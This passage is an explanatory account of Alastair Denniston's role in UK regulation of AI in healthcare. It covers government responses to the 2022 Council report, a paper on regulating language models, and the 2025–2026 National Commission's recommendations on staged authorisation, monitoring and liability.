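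The Council's last recommendation, to rely more on foreign regulators' decisions, fits less well with the rest. The Council suggested early recognition of approvals from places such as the United States, where a common route to approval is to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Some of the Council's interviewees thought it unsafe to approve AI this way. In a 2025 paper, Denniston and his co-authors put the share of AI devices that had used this route at close to two-thirds.

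### What the government accepted

The business secretary, Grant Shapps, sent an initial reply on the day of publication, 30 November 2022. A detailed reply followed on 10 March 2025, after a change of government. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the health minister Baroness Merron (2025) accepted ten recommendations and accepted the other five only "in principle". HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) incorrectly reported that ministers had accepted everything.

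| What the Council wanted | What the government offered |
|---|---|
| Long-term funding for the MHRA to regulate AI | Continued support for "appropriate funding", with no long-term settlement |
| Evidence before deployment that a program works locally | Guidance on staged introduction and on-site checks |
| Systems for updating models inside secure NHS data environments | Support for the idea, most of which lay outside the MHRA's remit |
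| Contracts that cover monitoring and a "plan B" | Guidance on withdrawal; contracts left to NHS purchasing rules |
| A public register with a plain-English statement of each product's use | The existing register, with no legal duty to publish the intended use |

Funding was the most important of the five because most of the others depend on it. Merron pointed to the £1 million the NHS AI Lab gave the MHRA in 2023 for the AI Airlock, a scheme in which the regulator uses real products to work through difficult questions. But the Airlock was a pilot due to end in spring 2025, and the Council had asked for a funding settlement that would let the MHRA recruit and keep specialists.

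Even when the government fully accepted a recommendation, it did not always commit to new action. It accepted the recommendation on training regulators, but said that the MHRA would expand its capacity "within existing resources". It accepted the recommendation on bias, saying that the law already required products to be safe for the people they were meant for, and promised guidance. Its firmest commitment was to stronger legal duties for manufacturers on post-market surveillance, which were due in June 2025.

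### Extending the argument to language models

Merron also asked officials to discuss a review of generative AI in healthcare with the Council, which had written its report before such systems were widely used. The AI and Digital Healthcare Group's evidence to Parliament did not mention language models either, but it described a "regulatory void" around health apps that were sold directly to the public and did not count as medical devices, even though some claimed to detect cancer or heart rhythm problems. Many language models would fall into the same gap. The group also warned about software with no apparent medical role, such as a program for booking appointments that might learn to favour people who usually turn up, making it harder for others to see a doctor.

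Denniston and 15 co-authors addressed the newer systems in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main point is that device regulation begins with a product's intended use. A program that grades retinal photographs has one use, so a regulator can assess how well it does that, but a language model can summarise a letter, suggest a diagnosis and answer a patient's question, and its maker may not have designed it for medicine.

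AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, show how unclear the line is between medical devices and other software. According to the paper, a scribe is not a medical device in the United States, probably is one in Britain and possibly is one in the European Union. Yet the note may affect what the next doctor does. If a scribe adds a false penicillin allergy and nobody deletes it, other doctors may copy it for years without knowing where it came from.

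Audits are also harder because the training data are too vast to inspect and the same question can produce different answers. A person usually has to read a long answer to judge it, which makes continuous monitoring expensive. Ong and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which openly available models did worse than clinicians at diagnosis, but that result is out of date as a guide to current models. The problem of intended use remains, and better models may make it worse because people will use them for more things.

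The paper proposes adaptive regulation, in which a regulator loosens its requirements while results are good and tightens them if there is evidence of harm. It also recommends sandboxes such as the AI Airlock, where developers and regulators can test products and rules under controlled conditions. For AI agents that carry out clinical tasks with little supervision, it suggests borrowing from the regulation of health services, because such an agent acts more like a skilled worker than a piece of equipment.

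Adaptive regulation works only if someone notices the harm. Ong and colleagues themselves explain that this is difficult with language models because clinicians don't have to report problems and often don't, nobody tracks unapproved uses, and errors in notes are hard to trace. A regulator that loosened its rules first would depend on monitoring for harm, which Denniston's group had told Parliament was weak.

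## Chairing the national commission on healthcare AI, 2025 and 2026

On 26 September 2025 the MHRA announced the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, with Denniston as chair. The commission's job was to recommend a new set of rules for AI products, which the government had promised in its ten-year plan for the NHS. Denniston had led work on a similar report for the Regulatory Horizons Council three years earlier, but the MHRA had not commissioned it.

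### An advisory body without powers

The Commission is non-statutory, so it has no legal powers and its advice is not binding. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists 12 members, including doctors, a lawyer, the heads of two international health AI organisations and an executive from an American hospital group. The MHRA also wanted the members' help with interim guidance on urgent matters, such as AI scribes that write up consultations.

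Denniston's deputy is Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. Hughes also chaired the working group on health systems. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, chaired the group on technology, and Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, chaired the group for government departments. A fourth group covered Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The Commission is only partly independent of the MHRA, although the MHRA calls it independent. According to the National Commission's research report, the MHRA sponsored the work, supplied the staff and oversaw the research. Commissioners were unpaid, but Denniston's centre, CERSI-AI, gets some of its funding from the MHRA, and another commissioner directs RADIANT, which has the same funders as CERSI-AI.

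Industry was also involved. HTN's *National commission launched to tackle regulatory challenges* (2025) reported that Google and Microsoft were represented, and techUK (2026), a trade body for technology companies, described close contact with Denniston and Tallon over the year. It makes sense to consult the people who build AI when writing rules for it, and the final report called for fines and tighter checks on some products, which few companies would have requested. The MHRA's influence is harder to discount, because the same report recommended giving it more powers.

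### Denniston's "AI realist" position

In November 2025, while the Commission was at work, Denniston published his own views in a guest blog for the MHRA, writing as the University of Birmingham's professor of regulatory science. He called AI the "X ray moment" of our time. People saw the potential of X-rays early on, but took time to learn how to use them without harming patients with radiation.

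Denniston also argued in the blog that absolute safety is impossible. He said that people take risks when they drive to work, and that regulators should likewise weigh a product's risks against its benefits. He considered delay a potential harm because patients go without a better test in the meantime and small companies may not survive a long wait for approval.

Denniston described himself as "an AI realist", neither an enthusiast nor fearful, in a February 2026 interview with Digital Health (*Alastair Denniston*, 2026). He tries to discourage "AI exceptionalism", the habit of treating AI as unlike any other technology, and thinks hospitals should ask the usual questions about whether it is ready, safe, effective and inclusive. But he accepts that bias and performance drift are worse problems with AI than with most other technologies. He raised the question of how much clinical work to automate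 but did not answer it.

Denniston would use AI where there is a real need, a technology that can meet it and a health system ready to use it. A hospital with a long queue for scans and an accurate program to read them still gains little if nobody has time to act on the alerts. He called the present overlap between the three "fairly modest", although the government set up the commission he chairs to speed up adoption.

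He argues for speed by comparing AI with current care. If an existing test is already very accurate, he told Digital Health, AI would probably not help, but if the test is poor, an imperfect program may still be a big improvement. If today's test misses 30 of every 100 cancers and a new program misses 15, doctors who keep using today's test while they wait for a version that misses only five will miss 15 more cancers in every 100 than they need to.

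That arithmetic holds only if the program also misses 15 in an ordinary clinic, and nobody knows whether a new product will. Denniston's answer is better monitoring: "The better your brakes, the faster you can go." But the NHS can act only on the errors it detects, and it is not good at spotting AI errors. A medical royal college put safety ahead of speed, telling the Commission that "speed of implementation cannot be prioritised over safety".

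The blog and the interview are both about healthcare. Neither gives a view on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

### Evidence from 12,000 people

The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 people contributed evidence. That total covers several kinds of evidence that deserve different weight.

The most quoted figures come from a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. Because respondents chose to take part, the figure is not a reliable measure of opinion across the country, or even within the NHS.

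The MHRA's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026) reports that 77% of patients and members of the public thought the rules too loose or somewhat loose, whereas 65% of industry respondents thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Among healthcare professionals, 52% thought the rules loose and 37% thought them restrictive. Among the organisations that employ them, 38% thought the rules loose and 48% thought them restrictive. On data privacy, 82% of patients and the public thought the rules insufficient, compared with 37% of industry respondents.

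The law firm Browne Jacobson, in its commentary *AI in healthcare*, took the main finding to be that the system needs significant reform but not a complete overhaul. That was the majority view among professionals, providers and industry. Patients and the public were split, with 35% favouring a complete overhaul and 34% significant reform.

The Commission also used nationally representative polling by Ipsos. In March and April 2026 the Health Foundation, a health think tank, ran workshops with Ipsos for 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The group was too small to measure national opinion, but its members had time to work through the subject. They put accuracy first and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. They also thought that rules should be proportionate to risk and that AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

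Denniston and Hughes wrote in their foreword to the MHRA summary that views become "more nuanced" once people discuss real examples and trade-offs. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for a Commission that wanted faster approval and had just heard from many patients who thought the rules were too loose.

### Staged authorisation and planned updates

The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They are the joint work of its members, even where they match what Denniston had already argued. That day he said that any innovation, including AI, "needs to earn its place and earn our trust".

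The most novel proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compared to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new product would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation only after it had performed well with real patients.

Suppose a hypothetical program looks for new strokes on head CT scans. In a trial at two teaching hospitals, it wrongly flagged 5% of the scans that showed no new stroke. The MHRA lets its maker supply it to a few other hospitals that have shown they can supervise it. A radiologist still reads every scan, and the hospitals record each error.

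One of these hospitals scans 1,000 people, 50 of whom have had a new stroke. The program finds 47 of them. It also wrongly flags 190 of the other 950, or 20%, because many of the hospital's patients are elderly and have scars from old strokes. Four in five of its alerts are false. The radiologist catches the three strokes the program missed, so those patients get treatment, but the false alarms delay other urgent scans. The MHRA could now withhold full authorisation until the company fixes the fault, or restrict the program to patients with no history of stroke.

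The patients in this example are safe only because the radiologist reads each scan properly. Healthcare professionals who answered the call for evidence warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. A tired radiologist might start to skim the scans that the program had cleared. HTN describes the likely partners as healthcare providers that can demonstrate sufficient readiness for AI. Results from these well-prepared hospitals may also overstate how well a program will work in the badly prepared ones that get it later.

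It is also unclear whether the supervised stage would count as research. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) welcomed the report but had asked the Commission to clarify which AI activities are research. That classification could determine what patients have to be told and who has to approve the work first. Commissioners also worried that long court cases would interrupt early access, and their March minutes record a suggestion of quick ways to settle disputes (National Commission, 2026).

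If the stroke company retrains its program to ignore old scars, it has a new version that nobody has authorised. The Commission thought the current rules made such updates too difficult. It wanted the MHRA to approve planned changes in advance. Regulators do this through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will carry out and control them.

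The stroke company's plan might allow retraining if the new version finds at least as many strokes on a fixed set of test scans, with fewer false alarms. Extending the software to brain tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment. The plan has to be broad enough to save time, but not so broad that the company can approve its own changes. The test scans will also go out of date as hospitals replace their scanners.

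### Monitoring and the gaps in device law

The Commission wanted checks to continue after full authorisation, with manufacturers reporting on performance more regularly and having a clear process for telling the MHRA when accuracy falls. It also wanted improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report suspected problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. Evidence to the Commission showed that heavy workloads discourage staff from reporting incidents and that some staff did not know the scheme covered devices.

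Regular performance figures would probably reveal more than Yellow Cards. If the stroke program's detection rate fell from 94% to 88%, each hospital might see only a few extra misses a year, and no single doctor would have reason to suspect a pattern. But compiling these figures takes staff time, because someone has to establish which patients really had strokes.

The Commission also recommended a new classification system based on clinical risk, with more oversight before use for some AI products now in Class I. Manufacturers certify devices in this lowest-risk class themselves, so regulators know little about the risks and benefits of the many AI products in it. The proposal is sensible, but it could mean more work for the approved bodies, which were already too few in 2022.

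Denniston and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that an AI scribe was probably a medical device in Britain. In later guidance, reported by HTN, the MHRA considered that a product is not a device under current law if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. It advised users to think carefully about how to deploy such products safely, which leaves most of that work to the hospital or GP practice.

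The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety problems in England, welcomed the Commission's report. But in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), it warned that nobody yet fully understands how AI note-taking affects patient safety, and it has begun its own investigation. The Commission proposed updating the definition of a medical device to make it clearer which products count as medical devices, but this could still leave AI note-taking tools unregulated.

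### Who is responsible, and who has the staff

Under the Commission's "shared-responsibility model", manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators would each have set duties. Contracts would state which risk controls the manufacturer handles and which the hospital does. For the stroke program, the manufacturer might have to warn hospitals if its accuracy fell, and the hospital might have to keep a radiologist available to check alerts. The aim is to stop frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility once a product is in use.

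A contract of this kind does not settle who compensates a patient harmed by the program. Respondents to the call for evidence disagreed about whether the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer should be liable, and at least 77% in every main group thought current liability law was insufficient or incomplete. The Commission only asked the health department to bring organisations together and make sure that patients have access to redress.

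The Commission also proposed a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for an AI product, and a shared collection of good practice, though neither supplies more staff. Jennifer Dixon, who sat on the Commission and runs the Health Foundation, said on publication day that the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from Lawrence's own university, praised the report and likewise said that much depends on what happens on the wards.

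The Commission wanted anyone to be able to look up safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, and patients to know when AI is used in their care. Incident reports would need to be presented carefully, because a program used on a million people will have more reports than a worse one used on a thousand.

The report also recommended fines for manufacturers that break the law. Fines might deter a company from hiding a fall in accuracy, but the MHRA has to find out about the fall before it can impose a fine. Nearly all of these recommendations give the MHRA more work. The agency's head told the UK Parliament that Brexit had ended its ability to share work across Europe, at about the time that Covid arrived.

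### The government's response

On 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after publication, the government accepted all 44 recommendations. The 2022 Council report did not receive a detailed reply for more than two years. A year before the new recommendations were known, Tallon had promised in the MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* to act on them, which makes the quick response less surprising.

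The government has accepted the commission's recommendations, but this does not by itself change the law. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) mentions ten priority areas and gives dates for the first steps.

| First step | Timetable set in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Applications for phase 3 of the AI Airlock | Opened 6 October 2026 |
| Choice of the first companies for phase 3 | November 2026 |
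| Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By December 2026 |
| Consultation on which products count as devices, and in which class | 2027 |
| Plan with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 |

The MHRA's AI Airlock was the only one of these already under way. It had received three more years of government funding, and its third phase will test ways to monitor devices after they go on sale. The government promised only to explore new pathways for staged authorisation, so the stroke program could not yet use the route described above. Device classification was the Commission's first recommendation, but changes to Class I have to wait for the 2027 consultation.

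In Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), Denniston said he was "delighted" and that the government had listened to the Commission and to the people who gave evidence. He also said the Airlock's new phase put the Commission's approach into action "from day one". This description is generous, because on day one the Airlock had only begun taking applications. It also works with a selected group of products, whereas the monitoring the Commission recommended would have to cover every AI device in use.
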